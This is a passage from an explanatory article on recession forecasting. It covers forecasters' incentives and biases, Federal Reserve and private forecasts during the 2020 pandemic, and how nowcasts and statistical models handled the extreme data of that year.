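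Both findings can be true, because each forecaster may react too strongly to their own signals and still know little about everyone else's. If a recession first shows up in trucking or bank lending, the forecasters who follow those industries may cut their forecasts too far while the others leave theirs unchanged, so the average forecast barely moves.

Even the average forecast seems to overreact eventually. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) reports that models with only slow updating cannot reproduce this overreaction, but models in which people extrapolate can. When a downturn deepens over several quarters, people who expect the latest change to continue predict too small a fall at first and too large a fall later. So a habit of mind may well play a part, though it looks more like assuming that recent trends will continue than like stubbornness.

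Slow updating could also affect the economy itself. Fuhrer, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, has a model in which the effects of shocks last longer because people update inefficiently.

### The cost of a false alarm

Forecasters may also see a recession coming and decide not to predict it, because wrongly predicting one makes a forecaster stand out more than missing one along with everyone else.

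Suppose a false alarm costs a forecaster three times as much as a miss, and let p be the probability of a recession. Predicting one has an expected cost of 3 × (1 − p), and staying quiet has an expected cost of p. The forecaster should predict a recession only if

3 × (1 − p) < p, which means p > 0.75

If a false alarm harms a forecaster three times as much as a missed recession, the forecaster will predict a recession only when its probability exceeds 75%, and will still predict growth at 70%. The cut-off is 50% if the two errors are equally harmful, and 25% if a miss is three times as harmful. Forecasters rarely put the chance of a recession anywhere near 75% before one starts, so these incentives alone could produce an almost unbroken record of misses.

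But forecasters who waited until they were 75% certain would seldom be wrong when they predicted a recession. We can check this against the counts in An and colleagues' study.

| Date of forecast | Recessions predicted, consensus | Share that happened | Recessions predicted, IMF | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 13 | 38% | 20 | 30% |
| October of the year before | 32 | 44% | 28 | 61% |
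| April of the same year | 111 | 76% | 105 | 77% |
| October of the same year | 151 | 78% | 140 | 81% |

Most of the consensus recession forecasts made before the year began were wrong, which suggests that forecasters don't wait until they are nearly certain before predicting a recession. This is only rough evidence, because there were few such forecasts, some put growth barely below zero, and a consensus is an average and not one person's decision.

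Fear of a false alarm also can't explain why the forecasts were so high. A forecaster who suspected a recession but didn't want to predict one could have forecast growth of 0.5%. Instead, the average forecast in October of the year before was still about 2%.

### Reputation and herding

Concern for their reputation could also make forecasters slow to revise, because clients pay for a coherent account of the economy and an economist who changes it every month may look unreliable. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that if forecasters want to be accurate but also dislike changing their forecasts, their revisions and errors are linked in the same way as in the two information models. The basic test therefore can't distinguish caution about reputation from lack of information.

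Coibion and Gorodnichenko looked for other evidence, again using inflation forecasts. Households and financial markets have no reputation as forecasters to protect, yet their expectations also adjusted slowly. Professional forecasts were at least as accurate as those implied by market prices, which would be surprising if professionals were holding back what they knew. Academic economists revised their forecasts faster than economists at commercial banks. Coibion and Gorodnichenko count this against the reputation theory, because academics forecast only for the public. But the result could also support the theory, since bank economists answer to clients and superiors, while tenured professors have little to fear from a bad forecast.

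The overreaction that Bordalo and colleagues found is harder to reconcile with the reputation theory, because people who dislike changing their forecasts should also revise too little as individuals.

Herding, or deliberately staying close to other forecasters, could have a similar effect. Forecasters can copy only forecasts that are already published, so copying would pull the new consensus towards the old one. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) finds that the errors of panelists in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters are significantly correlated. That doesn't prove herding, because forecasters who read the same statistics and are surprised by the same events will make similar errors without copying one another.

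The survey is also anonymous, so its panelists don't risk their public reputations by predicting a recession, yet they missed the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09 as well. But some probably submit the same forecasts they give their clients, in which case anonymity makes little difference.

### Official optimism

Official forecasters have another reason to avoid predicting a recession, because a public warning from a central bank or the IMF could frighten investors. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that the damage from risky mortgages seemed "likely to be contained", according to VoxEU. But Alan Greenspan was speaking to colleagues when he dismissed the idea of a recession in August 1990, so he can't have been trying to reassure the public.

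Beaudry and Willems (2018), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, examined the IMF's October forecasts for all its member countries from 1990 to 2016. On average, the forecast for the next year's growth was 0.58 percentage points too high. Beaudry and Willems define a recession as a year in which output per person fell, which is more common than a fall in total output. The IMF predicted 258 of the 1,094 such recessions, or 24%, and another 198 that did not happen.

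Some of the optimism depends on who makes the forecast. A mission chief leads the IMF's team for each country, and the IMF often moves chiefs between countries. Beaudry and Willems tracked 705 of them. Chiefs whose forecasts had been too optimistic elsewhere tended to make optimistic forecasts in their next country too. The equation accounted for 6% of the variation in forecast errors, which rose to 13% when the chief's identity was added.

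Beaudry and Willems found no strong evidence that an IMF lending programme itself makes forecasts more optimistic, once they allowed for lasting differences between countries. Political pressure should be strongest where the IMF is lending, since a gloomy forecast could make its own programme look like a failure. Forecasts for countries in IMF programmes were more optimistic than others, but only before that adjustment was there strong evidence of a link.

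Too much optimism may even help cause recessions. To separate cause from effect, Beaudry and Willems used only the forecast optimism they could predict from the mission chief's record in other countries. Countries with over-optimistic forecasts were more likely to have a recession later, apparently because governments and private borrowers took on more debt.

Still, an average bias of 0.58 points is small compared with the IMF's average October error of 5.15 points for recession years in An and colleagues' data. The bias may also partly result from missed recessions rather than cause them. If 12% of years are recessions, and forecasts are 5.15 points too high in those years and right on average in all others, the overall bias is 0.12 × 5.15, or about 0.6 points. A forecaster who always gave the most likely outcome, with no wish to please anyone, could show the same bias.

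### What the missed booms rule out

Forecasters also fail to predict booms. This counts against optimism as the explanation for missed recessions, and it is the best evidence that fear of false alarms isn't the main cause, because someone afraid of wrongly predicting a recession has no reason to underestimate a boom. An and colleagues therefore think the missed booms point, to some extent, to a lack of information and to models that always return to normal growth.

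This argument works only against incentives that push forecasts upwards. Forecasters who are afraid of standing out or slow to change their minds would miss booms as well as recessions.

These accounts seem to leave most of the error unexplained. Removing both slow revision and average optimism would have lowered the October forecasts for recession years by perhaps 1.2 points, out of an error of about five. Most of the rest probably reflects information that forecasters did not have or did not know how to use, but we can't tell from published forecasts whether some of them kept their worst fears to themselves. Comparing forecasters' anonymous recession probabilities with the forecasts they publish under their own names could help settle this.

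## What did forecasters expect in the first four months of 2020?

In early 2020, forecasters could see the cause of a recession weeks before it arrived, which is rare. China sealed off Wuhan on January 23, and about eight weeks later American states began ordering people to stay at home. The Federal Reserve's internal papers from this period show what its economists told colleagues in confidence, without having to keep clients or reassure the public.

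The NBER dates the recession from February to April 2020, making it the shortest on record in the United States. Output fell at an annual rate of about 5% in the first quarter and 28.0% in the second, then rose by 34.9% in the third and a little over 4% in the fourth. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2020) had put the second-quarter fall at 31.4% in its third estimate, published in September 2020.

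Unemployment rose from 3.5% in February to 14.8% in April, then fell to 6.7% by December. Employers cut about 20.5 million jobs in April. World output fell by about 3% over the year.

Most of the American forecasts below are for growth from the last quarter of 2019 to the last quarter of 2020. Output fell by only about 1% on that measure, compared with 2.2% for the calendar year, because much of the lost output had returned by the autumn. A forecaster could therefore come close to the 1% figure and still miss the collapse in the middle of the year.

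### January and February

The Federal Reserve's staff finished their first forecast of the year on January 17, six days before China locked down Wuhan. Their *Report to the FOMC on Economic Conditions and Monetary Policy* (2020), known as the Tealbook, forecast growth of 2.3% in 2020 and a fall in unemployment to 3.3%. (The FOMC, or Federal Open Market Committee, sets US interest rates.) Private forecasters expected growth of 1.8%, both in Blue Chip's January survey and in the latest Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), from November.

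The staff's main worries were trade disputes, the world economy and Boeing's halt to 737 MAX production. They thought the risk of a downturn had eased somewhat because the United States and China had just signed a trade agreement and hiring was strong. The IMF was also fairly optimistic that month, forecasting 3.3% world growth.

Fed officials mentioned the virus 17 times at their meeting in late January, according to Axios' *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response*, mostly as a risk to financial markets and to growth abroad. James Bullard, president of the St. Louis Fed, said that "if the past is a guide, this'll be scary, but temporary". That was a reasonable guess, because the SARS outbreak of 2003 had done little damage to the American economy.

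Private forecasters became slightly more optimistic in February, the month the recession began. Blue Chip's average forecast for growth in 2020 rose to 1.9% on February 10, and the SPF's median rose to 2.0% on February 14. Both surveys came out before the large outbreaks in Italy, South Korea and Iran, so they probably took little account of a wider epidemic.

Those outbreaks changed minds at the Fed. On an emergency call on March 2, its chair, Jerome Powell, told colleagues that hoping for containment had seemed reasonable only ten days earlier. According to the Federal Reserve's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 2, 2020* (2020), the staff had so far cut their growth forecast for the year by about 0.3 percentage points. They called this scenario "pretty mild" and described two worse ones, in which unemployment rose to 4.3% or nearly 6% by the end of the year.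 Stacey Tevlin, who presented the domestic outlook, said that all three seemed plausible. Powell still saw a good chance that the expansion would continue, and the committee agreed to cut interest rates by half a percentage point.

### The forecast of March 6

Four days later, the staff forecast growth of 2.1% in 2020, only 0.2 points lower than in January. They expected growth at an annual rate of 1.4% in the first half of the year and 2.9% in the second. The Federal Reserve's March 6 *Report to the FOMC* breaks down the effect of the virus on growth in each quarter, in percentage points at an annual rate. Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

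| Effect on US growth in 2020 | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker exports, excluding travel | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Less international travel | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shortages of imported parts | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fear, uncertainty and prevention at home | −0.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Government purchases | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

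For the first quarter, the staff treated the virus mainly as a foreign problem that would reduce American exports. For the second, they expected people to travel less, avoid crowds and put off investment. They estimated that these effects would reduce annualized growth by 1.1 percentage points, which is less than 0.3% of a quarter's output.

The forecast for jobs was similarly mild. The staff thought the virus would reduce hiring by 20,000 in March and by about 50,000 a month from April to June, or 170,000 jobs in all. They still expected private employers to add 108,000 jobs a month in the second quarter. The job loss in April was about 400 times the effect they had forecast for that month. Even after a partial recovery in May and June, the country had about 13 million fewer jobs in June than in March.

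The staff also expected no lasting damage. Their forecast for output at the end of 2022 was slightly higher than it had been in January, because interest rates had fallen and they had become more optimistic about the labor force.

The staff warned that they had limited confidence in their projections. For their main forecast, they assumed that outbreaks in other large economies would be less severe than China's, with local flare-ups and only a small share of people infected. They wrote that a more severe outbreak was quite possible, and devoted the report's entire risk section to the virus.

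### What the staff thought could go wrong

That section contains two scenarios in which the epidemic is worse than in the main forecast. The staff simulated them with FRB/US and SIGMA, a model that also covers other countries. The table compares them with what happened. First-half growth is at an annual rate, and the moderate scenario's full-year growth is calculated from its two half-years.

| | Moderate outbreak | Severe pandemic | Outcome |
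|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed infections | 25% of the population | Half the workforce | |
| Assumed deaths among those infected | 0.1% | 2% | |
| Growth, first half of 2020 | 0.4% | −1.8% | About −17% |
| Growth over 2020 | About 0.9% | −1.3% | About −1% |
| Unemployment, end of 2020 | 4.3% | 5.8% | 6.8% |

The severe scenario matches the year's outcome well in the last two rows, but largely by coincidence. It described a long, fairly shallow recession in which unemployment peaked at 6% in early 2021. Actual unemployment rose to more than twice that peak within two months and then fell quickly. Congress also passed $2.3 trillion of emergency aid in late March, while the staff's forecast earlier that month had included about $8 billion of extra government purchases.

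The scenarios were mild partly because illness was modeled as missed workdays. In the severe scenario, half of all workers caught the virus and 80% of those missed ten days of work. That averages four days per worker, or about 1.6% of a 250-day working year. In the moderate scenario, a quarter of the population caught it and half of those infected missed ten days, or 0.5% of the year's work. Sick leave on this scale cannot cause a collapse close to that of 2020, even if every infected worker stays at home.

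The staff allowed for social distancing as well as sick leave. In the severe scenario, they also assumed that share prices fell 20% below the main forecast, risky companies paid more to borrow and the dollar rose by 10%. Ordinary recessions spread through these same channels. The economists described the simulations as crude approximations. The severe scenario was bad by the standard of a normal downturn, since interest rates stayed near zero until 2024.

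They attached no probabilities to the scenarios. When they simulated random shocks around their main forecast, they found a 6% chance of a recession within a year. They also calculated a 70% range for growth over 2020, from 1.1% to 3.5%. For these simulations, they drew the shocks from the errors that FRB/US had made between 1969 and 2018, and no event in those years had closed restaurants, schools and airports all at once. Repeating such a simulation a million times would not have added the missing kind of event. (Some of the staff's other models gave much higher recession probabilities, but they relied on financial indicators such as the term spread.)

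The staff's one-year growth-at-risk calculation was no more alarming. It put a 5% chance on growth falling short of their forecast by 1.8 percentage points or more, and they remarked that this range was not particularly wide. Their written assessment gave a better warning, since it judged uncertainty to be substantially greater than usual and the risks to growth to be mainly on the downside.

### The meeting of March 15

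Nine days later, with the main forecast already obsolete, the committee met by video on a Sunday and cut interest rates to nearly zero. Tevlin presented two new scenarios at the meeting. In the milder one, output fell at an annual rate of 2% in the second quarter, stayed flat in the third and ended the year 0.6% higher. In the harsher one, output fell at annual rates of 8% in the second quarter and 3% in the third, and unemployment rose above 6.5%.

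The staff had built these numbers in two ways. They started from published studies of pandemics and added financial stress, and they also went through the categories of spending the virus was likely to hit. For the milder scenario, they assumed a 15% drop in eating out, vacations and attendance at public events. Tevlin warned that this might be "too timid" given how quickly places were closing.

Loretta Mester, president of the Cleveland Fed, told the meeting that sales at a large national department store chain had already fallen by 60% to 70% across the country as of Friday. That was a far larger drop than the staff had assumed for the most exposed kinds of spending, though it was only one retailer over a few days, and some of its customers were presumably buying elsewhere.

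In the transcript of the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 15, 2020* (2020), Tevlin said that the private forecasters the Fed staff followed most closely were generally between the two scenarios and nearer to the milder one. She had seen nobody forecast anything as bad as the harsher one, but added that "they may just be behind". The transcript also includes mentions of two private forecasters who already expected a recession, the firm Macroeconomic Advisers and the economist Ed Hyman.

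The officials themselves disagreed about whether there would be one:

- Richard Clarida, the Fed's vice chair, expected output to fall in the second quarter but thought good policy could avert a recession. He forecast growth of about 1¼% for the year.
- Raphael Bostic of the Atlanta Fed had no recession in his main forecast.
- Bullard said it was "not a recession yet". He could imagine output falling at an annual rate of 10% in the second quarter but did not think the situation was that bad.
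- Neel Kashkari of the Minneapolis Fed expected a recession like that of 2001.
- Robert Kaplan of the Dallas Fed expected a recession and a fall in output for the year.
- Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed expected a recession somewhere between the staff's two scenarios.

Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "recession". Clarida and Bullard seem to have been using the newspapers' rule of two consecutive quarters of falling output, since they expected output to fall in the second quarter and doubted only that it would fall again in the third. Neither expected it to fall in the first quarter, for which the staff's latest estimate was growth of 0.6%. NBER later dated the start of the recession to the month before.

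Several speakers admitted that they were guessing. Powell expected output to shrink in the second quarter, "maybe by a substantial number", and to grow again by the fourth. Charles Evans of the Chicago Fed thought the uncertainty was impossible to quantify. Clarida said that his main forecast from two weeks earlier was now among the most optimistic of the possible outcomes. By mid-March, the officials were cutting their forecasts every few days and were still far too optimistic, so reluctance to revise was not the main problem.

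### April

Unemployment claims were the first figures to show the scale of the collapse. On March 26, the government reported that 3.3 million people had filed for benefits in a single week, nearly five times the previous record. About 22 million filed in the four weeks to April 11. The Fed's staff also had payroll records from the company ADP, which suggested that the number of paid employees fell by 17½ million between mid-February and April 4.

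With this information, the Federal Reserve staff abandoned their earlier outlook. In their April 17 *Report to the FOMC*, they forecast that output would fall at an annual rate of 37.4% in the second quarter and rise at a rate of 28.9% in the third. They started from a plan by public health experts that divided social distancing into three stages. They assumed that strict stay-at-home orders would last until the end of May, that states would lift them gradually by the end of August, and that life would return essentially to normal only in the last quarter of 2021, with a vaccine widely available.

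The next table follows forecasts of the second quarter of 2020. The third column removes the compounding from the annual rate.

| Forecast | Second quarter, annual rate | Change in the quarter itself | Growth over 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed staff, January 17 | 2.6% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| Fed staff, March 6 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| Fed staff, March 15, milder scenario | −2% | −0.5% | 0.6% |
| Fed staff, March 15, harsher scenario | −8% | −2.1% | |
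| Fed staff, April 17 | −37.4% | −11.1% | −4.3% |
| Median outside forecast, late March to April 17 | −28.0% | −7.9% | −4.3% |
| Outcome, current figures | −28.0% | −7.9% | About −1% |

The median outside forecast for the second quarter was exactly right by today's figures. The staff had collected 17 forecasts for the quarter from banks, research firms and the Blue Chip survey, ranging from a fall of 11.5% (Jefferies) to one of 45% (HSBC). The match was partly luck, because the median mixes older forecasts, which tended to be too optimistic, with newer ones, which tended to be too pessimistic even though forecasters knew more by then. The six forecasts from April 13 or later had a median fall of 34.5%.

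Forecasters revised their predictions very quickly in the second half of March 2020, though they may typically revise slowly in other recessions. In mid-March, most private forecasts for the second quarter were closer to −2% than to −8%. By March 27, the Japanese bank Nomura was forecasting −41.7%.

Nearly all forecasters expected a weaker rebound than the one that came. HSBC was the only outside forecaster to predict third-quarter growth at least as fast as the actual 34.9%. The IMF forecast in April that US output would fall 5.9% in 2020, but it fell 2.2%. Its forecast of a 3.0% fall in world output was about right.

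The Fed staff's job forecasts show the same change from April to May. The staff predicted a loss of 21½ million jobs in April, and the actual loss was about 20.5 million. For May they predicted a further loss of more than three million, but employers added over two million. They expected unemployment of 16% in April and 18% in May, but the actual rates were 14.8% and 13.2%. They had warned, though, that the official rate might be lower than they expected, because people who lose a job and do not look for another do not count as unemployed.

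The staff's estimate for April was more a nowcast than a forecast, because most of the losses were already in the payroll records. May was the first month that tested the staff's ability to forecast, and they got the direction wrong.

### Did studies of pandemics come closer?

Some economists had estimated the economic effects of a pandemic well before 2020. In 2006, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published estimates for an influenza pandemic. In its severe scenario, modelled on the 1918 pandemic, about 90 million Americans would fall ill, two million would die, and output over the following year would be about 4¼% lower than without a pandemic. In a milder scenario, based on the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, the loss would be about 1%. The CBO had estimated the loss in the severe scenario at about 5% in an earlier version, from December 2005.

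The CBO estimated how much work people would miss through illness and death, then added a fall in demand for services such as restaurants and tourism. The Fed's staff wrote in March 2020 that this approach had informed their own scenarios, to which they added global effects, financial stress and a monetary policy response. They also cited a 2006 study by Warwick McKibbin and Alexandra Sidorenko, who estimated that American output would fall by 1.4% in a pandemic that killed 0.23% of those infected and by 5.5% in one that killed 2.3%.

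McKibbin returned to the subject with Roshen Fernando in *The Global Macroeconomic Impacts of COVID-19*, published on March 2, 2020. They used a large model of the world economy to simulate seven scenarios. In three of these, a pandemic spread worldwide within the year and killed roughly 240,000, 590,000 and 1.1 million Americans. The corresponding losses of American output in 2020 were about 2%, 5% and 8%.

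In January, forecasters expected American output to grow by about 2% in calendar year 2020. It fell by 2.2%, a shortfall of about four points. COVID-19 killed somewhat fewer than 400,000 Americans that year. Interpolating between McKibbin and Fernando's first two pandemic scenarios gives a loss of about 3% for that number of deaths, fairly close to the actual shortfall. On the same day, the Fed's staff cut their forecast by 0.3 points.

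This comparison flatters the scenarios. McKibbin and Fernando did not say which of the seven was most likely, and their estimates for the United States ran from almost no loss to about 8%, so one of them was bound to be fairly near the truth. Someone would still have had to choose the right one in early March. All these studies also give losses for a whole year, and they are no guide to a collapse and rebound within six months. And the actual loss would presumably have been larger without the government's aid, which the Fed's staff estimated would add 4.6 points to growth over 2020. (That estimate included another $1 trillion of aid that Congress had not yet approved.)

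Still, anyone who took the scenarios seriously would have known by early March that a pandemic could easily turn 2% growth into a recession. The staff did take them seriously and cited two of the older studies, but they left the larger effects in the risk section and assumed in their main forecast that the epidemic would stay small.

### The epidemic or its effect on the economy?

Forecasters in March 2020 expected too small an epidemic, and they underestimated how much an epidemic of a given size would reduce output. The second mistake is harder to excuse, because estimating the effect on output is closer to an economist's job than predicting the size of an epidemic.

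The staff's scenarios give a rough way to separate the two mistakes. On March 6, the staff forecast growth at an annual rate of 1.4% in the first half of the year, but the outcome was about −17%, an error of more than 18 points. If they had assumed a severe pandemic, they would have forecast −1.8%, so correcting the first mistake would have removed only about three points of the error. The true reduction is probably even smaller, because the severe scenario was much deadlier than the real epidemic. Under that scenario, half the population would have caught the virus and 2% of them would have died, which means more than three million American deaths.

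Rosengren's March 15 forecast supports the same conclusion. Doctors in Boston had told him that an optimistic outcome would be 65 million infections and 650,000 deaths, far more deaths than the country had from COVID-19 that year. Even so, he expected output to fall at a rate of only 2% to 8% in the second quarter, less than a third of the actual rate.

China may be the clearest case, because the staff greatly underestimated the damage there even though they did not have to guess the course of the epidemic or the government's response. The first wave was largely over by March 6, and the staff knew that the authorities had quarantined Wuhan and 15 other cities and shut factories across the country. They had also seen business surveys plunge and could follow travel and coal use almost daily. From this they estimated that Chinese output was falling at an annual rate of 8%, or about 2% in the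 quarter. China's statistics office later reported a fall of 9.8% in the quarter, or about 34% at an annual rate.

The two mistakes are connected, however. The American epidemic was smaller than in the severe scenario partly because people stayed at home, which also caused most of the economic damage. A country that had carried on as normal might have had more deaths and a smaller fall in output, at least for a while. Forecasters most needed to predict how widely governments would close businesses and how much people would avoid them anyway.

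The staff had listed nearly all the relevant measures on March 6. They expected officials to close schools, cancel events, restrict travel and quarantine people if the virus became common enough, and they expected many people to avoid shops and restaurants voluntarily. They did not expect these measures to stop so much activity at once. By April 17, when they could observe the response, they overestimated the damage instead, with a forecast for the second quarter that was about nine points too low at an annual rate.

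The staff's scenario for a second wave was also much too pessimistic about the economy. They considered it about as plausible as their main April forecast. It assumed major new outbreaks towards the end of 2020 and a return to strict stay-at-home orders by early 2021. In this scenario, unemployment was 12.8% at the end of 2021. The outbreaks came, and that winter's wave killed more Americans than the one in the spring. But most states did not order people to stay at home again, and unemployment fell to about 4% by the end of 2021.

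## How did nowcasts and statistical models cope with the data of 2020?

The Fed staff's forecasts of 2020 relied heavily on judgement, so GDPNow is a better test of a model. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta has published this nowcast of US growth since 2014 without adjusting its results. GDPNow missed the start of the collapse but later came close to the first official figures for the second and third quarters. Models that forecast further ahead had a more serious problem, because economists could no longer estimate them in the usual way once their data included 2020.

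### How a nowcast fills in the missing months

Late in March, a nowcaster may have retail sales for January and February, exports for January only, and almost nothing for March. GDPNow fills these gaps with forecasts. According to the slides in TABE's *The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model during the pandemic* (2021), it divides GDP into 13 components, such as exports and housing investment, and works in three steps:

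1. A factor model forecasts the monthly figures that are still missing. It reduces many series to a few common movements, called factors, and uses these to project each series.
2. A bridge equation, which is a regression, turns the monthly figures for a component into a growth rate for the quarter. It uses both the published months and the forecast ones.
3. Monthly data are a poor guide to some components, such as investment in intellectual property. GDPNow therefore makes a second forecast with a VAR, from past quarterly figures alone, and averages the two. The bridge equation usually gets more weight as more months come in.

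One missing month can greatly change an estimate of quarterly growth. Suppose a made-up index of spending on services rises by 0.2 points a month, from 99.6 in October to 100.4 in February. If the model estimates March at 100.6, average spending in the first quarter is 0.6% higher than in the fourth, or 2.4% at an annual rate. If spending instead falls by 9.5% from February to March, the same calculation gives a fall of 10.2% at an annual rate.

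The low March figure also lowers growth in the next quarter. Even if spending stayed at its March level through June, the second-quarter average would be 6.5% below the first-quarter average, a fall of 23.5% at an annual rate.

### The missing March of 2020

American spending on services fell by 9.5% in March 2020, a record for one month. GDPNow's final estimate was that output fell at an annual rate of about 1% in the first quarter, while BEA's first estimate was 4.8%. The gap of 3.8 points was by far the largest error in any of the model's final estimates.

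The Atlanta Fed traced the error to services. For March, the model had services data only on restaurant meals and electricity and gas use. With the correct figures for other services, it would have slightly overstated the fall in consumer spending. So the bridge equations worked well enough, but the forecast of the missing March data failed.

Private forecasters did better because they could use the news and data that GDPNow does not use, such as unemployment claims or restaurant bookings. The consensus was a fall of 3.3% in a Wall Street Journal survey in early April and 5.3% in a CNBC survey shortly before the release. Even BEA departed from its routine and estimated part of March's spending from credit card transactions.

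Before the pandemic, GDPNow had been as accurate as the Blue Chip consensus. From 2014 to 2019, GDPNow's final estimates missed BEA's first figure by an average of 0.51 points, and the consensus missed by 0.52. From early 2020 to mid-2021, the averages were 2.20 for GDPNow and 1.58 for the consensus. TABE also breaks GDPNow's errors down by component. The average error in the contribution of consumer spending rose from 0.15 to 1.58 points, and the error for government spending rose from 0.20 to 1.64, but the error for housing investment hardly changed. Before 2020, errors in different components had also tended to cancel out.

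The comparison is somewhat unfair to GDPNow, since the consensus averages 40 to 60 forecasts. Compared with individual forecasters, the model did especially badly only in the first and fourth quarters of 2020. In both quarters, infections were rising, and the resulting fall in activity did not yet show in the monthly data.

### Two nowcasts of the same quarter

GDPNow's estimate of second-quarter GDP growth was higher than most private forecasts until May 8, when the government published April's job losses. The estimate then dropped from −17.6% to −34.9% at an annual rate, and it was still −34.3% in the last week of July.

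The New York Fed published its own nowcast, from a single factor model that covered the whole economy. Sengezer (2020), in *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 falls to -35.5%*, reported that it stood at −35.5% on May 29, two months before the first official figure and less than three points from it. A week later the nowcast rose to −25.5%, which Sengezer (2020), in *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 rebounds to -25.5%*, attributes mainly to good news on jobs, business surveys and trade. Calculated Risk (2020), in *Q2 GDP Forecasts*, reported that by July 24 it was −14.3%, while the bank Merrill Lynch was forecasting −36%.

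The table compares the two models' late estimates with BEA's first figures.

| US growth, annual rate | GDPNow | New York Fed | BEA's first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter, last nowcast | −32.1% | −13.7% | −32.9% |
| Third quarter, late October | 36.2% | 13.75% | 33.1% |

The second-quarter figures come from Xinhua (2020), FXStreet's *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q3 2020 rises to 16.8%* (2020) and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2020). The third-quarter figures come from FXStreet's *US Third Quarter GDP Preview* (2020) and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, Third Quarter 2020 (Advance Estimate)* (2020).

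The New York Fed's nowcast changes whenever a new figure differs from the model's prediction, and May's job gains far exceeded that prediction. But a quarter's growth depends on the average level of output over its three months, and employment in June was still far below its March level. The model probably raised its estimate of the quarter's growth too much after one good month, because economists had estimated its weights in calmer times.

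In the third quarter, the New York Fed's estimate was far too low and GDPNow's was slightly too high. Axios (2020) reported in September that GDPNow had risen mainly because of strong business surveys and government data on jobs and GDP. The New York model gave less weight to those surveys and more to trade data. Imports, which are subtracted when calculating GDP, were growing, partly because of medical equipment from China. Such differences in weights mattered little before 2020, but in the third quarter they helped produce a gap of more than 22 percentage points between the two estimates.

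GDPNow also had trouble with the after-effects. Sales by state and local governments, a small item in the accounts, fell sharply in the second quarter of 2021. The model extrapolated an even larger fall for the third quarter, but these sales partly recovered.

### How a few quarters ruin a model

Extreme figures do more lasting damage when economists use them to estimate a model. Take the one-variable model again, with its 2.5% average and 35% carry-over, but with slightly smaller shocks, so that growth has a variance of 6.25. An economist with 100 quarters of such data estimates the carry-over, or persistence, by least squares, with the average held fixed. The formula multiplies each quarter's deviation by the next quarter's, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared deviations:

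218.75 / 625 = 0.35

Then come four quarters with growth of −5%, −33%, +38% and +4%, roughly as in 2020. (The 38% is from Ho's review of pandemic forecasting. BEA's figure was about 33%, which would give similar results.) The deviations are −7.5, −35.5, +35.5 and +1.5. If growth was average just before, the estimate becomes

(218.75 + 266.25 − 1,260.25 + 53.25) / (625 + 56.25 + 1,260.25 + 1,260.25) ≈ −0.23

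Squaring gives large deviations disproportionate weight. The second quarter's squared deviation, 1,260, is twice the total for the 100 ordinary quarters. The next table shows what happens if the economist re-estimates the model after each new figure.

| Latest quarter in the data | Estimated persistence | Forecast for next quarter | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of 2020 | 0.35 | −0.1% | −33% |
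| Second | 0.71 | −22.8% | +38% |
| Third | −0.40 | −11.7% | +4% |
| Fourth | −0.23 | 2.2% | |

After the second quarter, persistence appears to have doubled, because a bad quarter has just led to a far worse one. After the third quarter, it appears negative. If the economist had not updated the model, leaving persistence at 0.35, the forecasts for the third and fourth quarters would have been −9.9% and +14.9%, which are also bad but closer to the actual figures.

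The distorted estimates also affect later forecasts. With an estimated persistence of −0.23, the model forecasts 3.3% growth after a quarter at −1%, while the true relationship gives 1.3%. The estimated standard deviation of the shocks rises from 2.3 to 5.4 points, so the chance of a fall in output after a normal quarter appears to be 32% instead of 14%. Waiting for better data is impractical, because it would take about 330 more ordinary quarters, or over 80 years, to bring the persistence estimate back up to zero.

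Real models have the same problem. Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri estimated an ordinary monthly VAR with the pandemic months included, and Ho reports that some of its forecasts showed a recession deepening without end.

### Allowing for larger shocks

Lenza and Primiceri's remedy changes the VAR equation by one term:

X(t) = B X(t−1) + s(t) C e(t)

The new term, s(t), sets the size of the shocks. It equals 1 until February 2020. The two economists estimate it separately for March, April and May, then assume that it gradually returns to 1. Each month's weight in estimating B is 1/s(t)², so a month with shocks 15 times as large as usual counts 1/225 as much as a normal month. In the example above, giving the four quarters of 2020 a weight of 1/225 brings the estimated persistence back to 0.34.

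This protects the estimates and widens the range of likely outcomes, since the model now allows for more large shocks to come. Ho compares the model's June 2020 forecasts with those of an ordinary VAR that Lenza and Primiceri estimated only on data through February. The point forecasts were similar, but the ordinary VAR's 95% range was so narrow that the actual figures fell outside it or at its edge. By September the two models' ranges were about equally wide.

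The test was fairly easy, because Lenza and Primiceri gave the model the path of unemployment, using actual figures through September and private forecasts after that. The model only had to predict employment, spending and prices given that path. Ho thinks that without it the model would have missed the quick fall in unemployment, because B was unchanged and unemployment had always fallen slowly in the past.

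A rough calculation shows how much the assumed persistence of unemployment affects a forecast. The unemployment rate rose by 11.3 percentage points between February and April 2020. If 95% of a rise normally carried over from one month to the next, the rate would still have been 11.0% in December. It was actually 6.7%, which implies that only about 85% carried over each month.

Modelers also have to choose how quickly shocks return to their normal size. Andrea Carriero and three co-authors compared a model in which the size of shocks drifts gradually with one that also allows single jumps. With only gradual drift, the turmoil of March and April fades slowly in the model, so its forecast ranges stay very wide. In the one-variable example, the 90% range for next quarter is normally about four points either side of the forecast. If shocks are still ten times their usual size, the range is 38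 points either side, too wide to be useful. Allowing for single jumps made the ranges narrower and, in Ho's view, arguably more reasonable.

### Leaving 2020 out of the estimates

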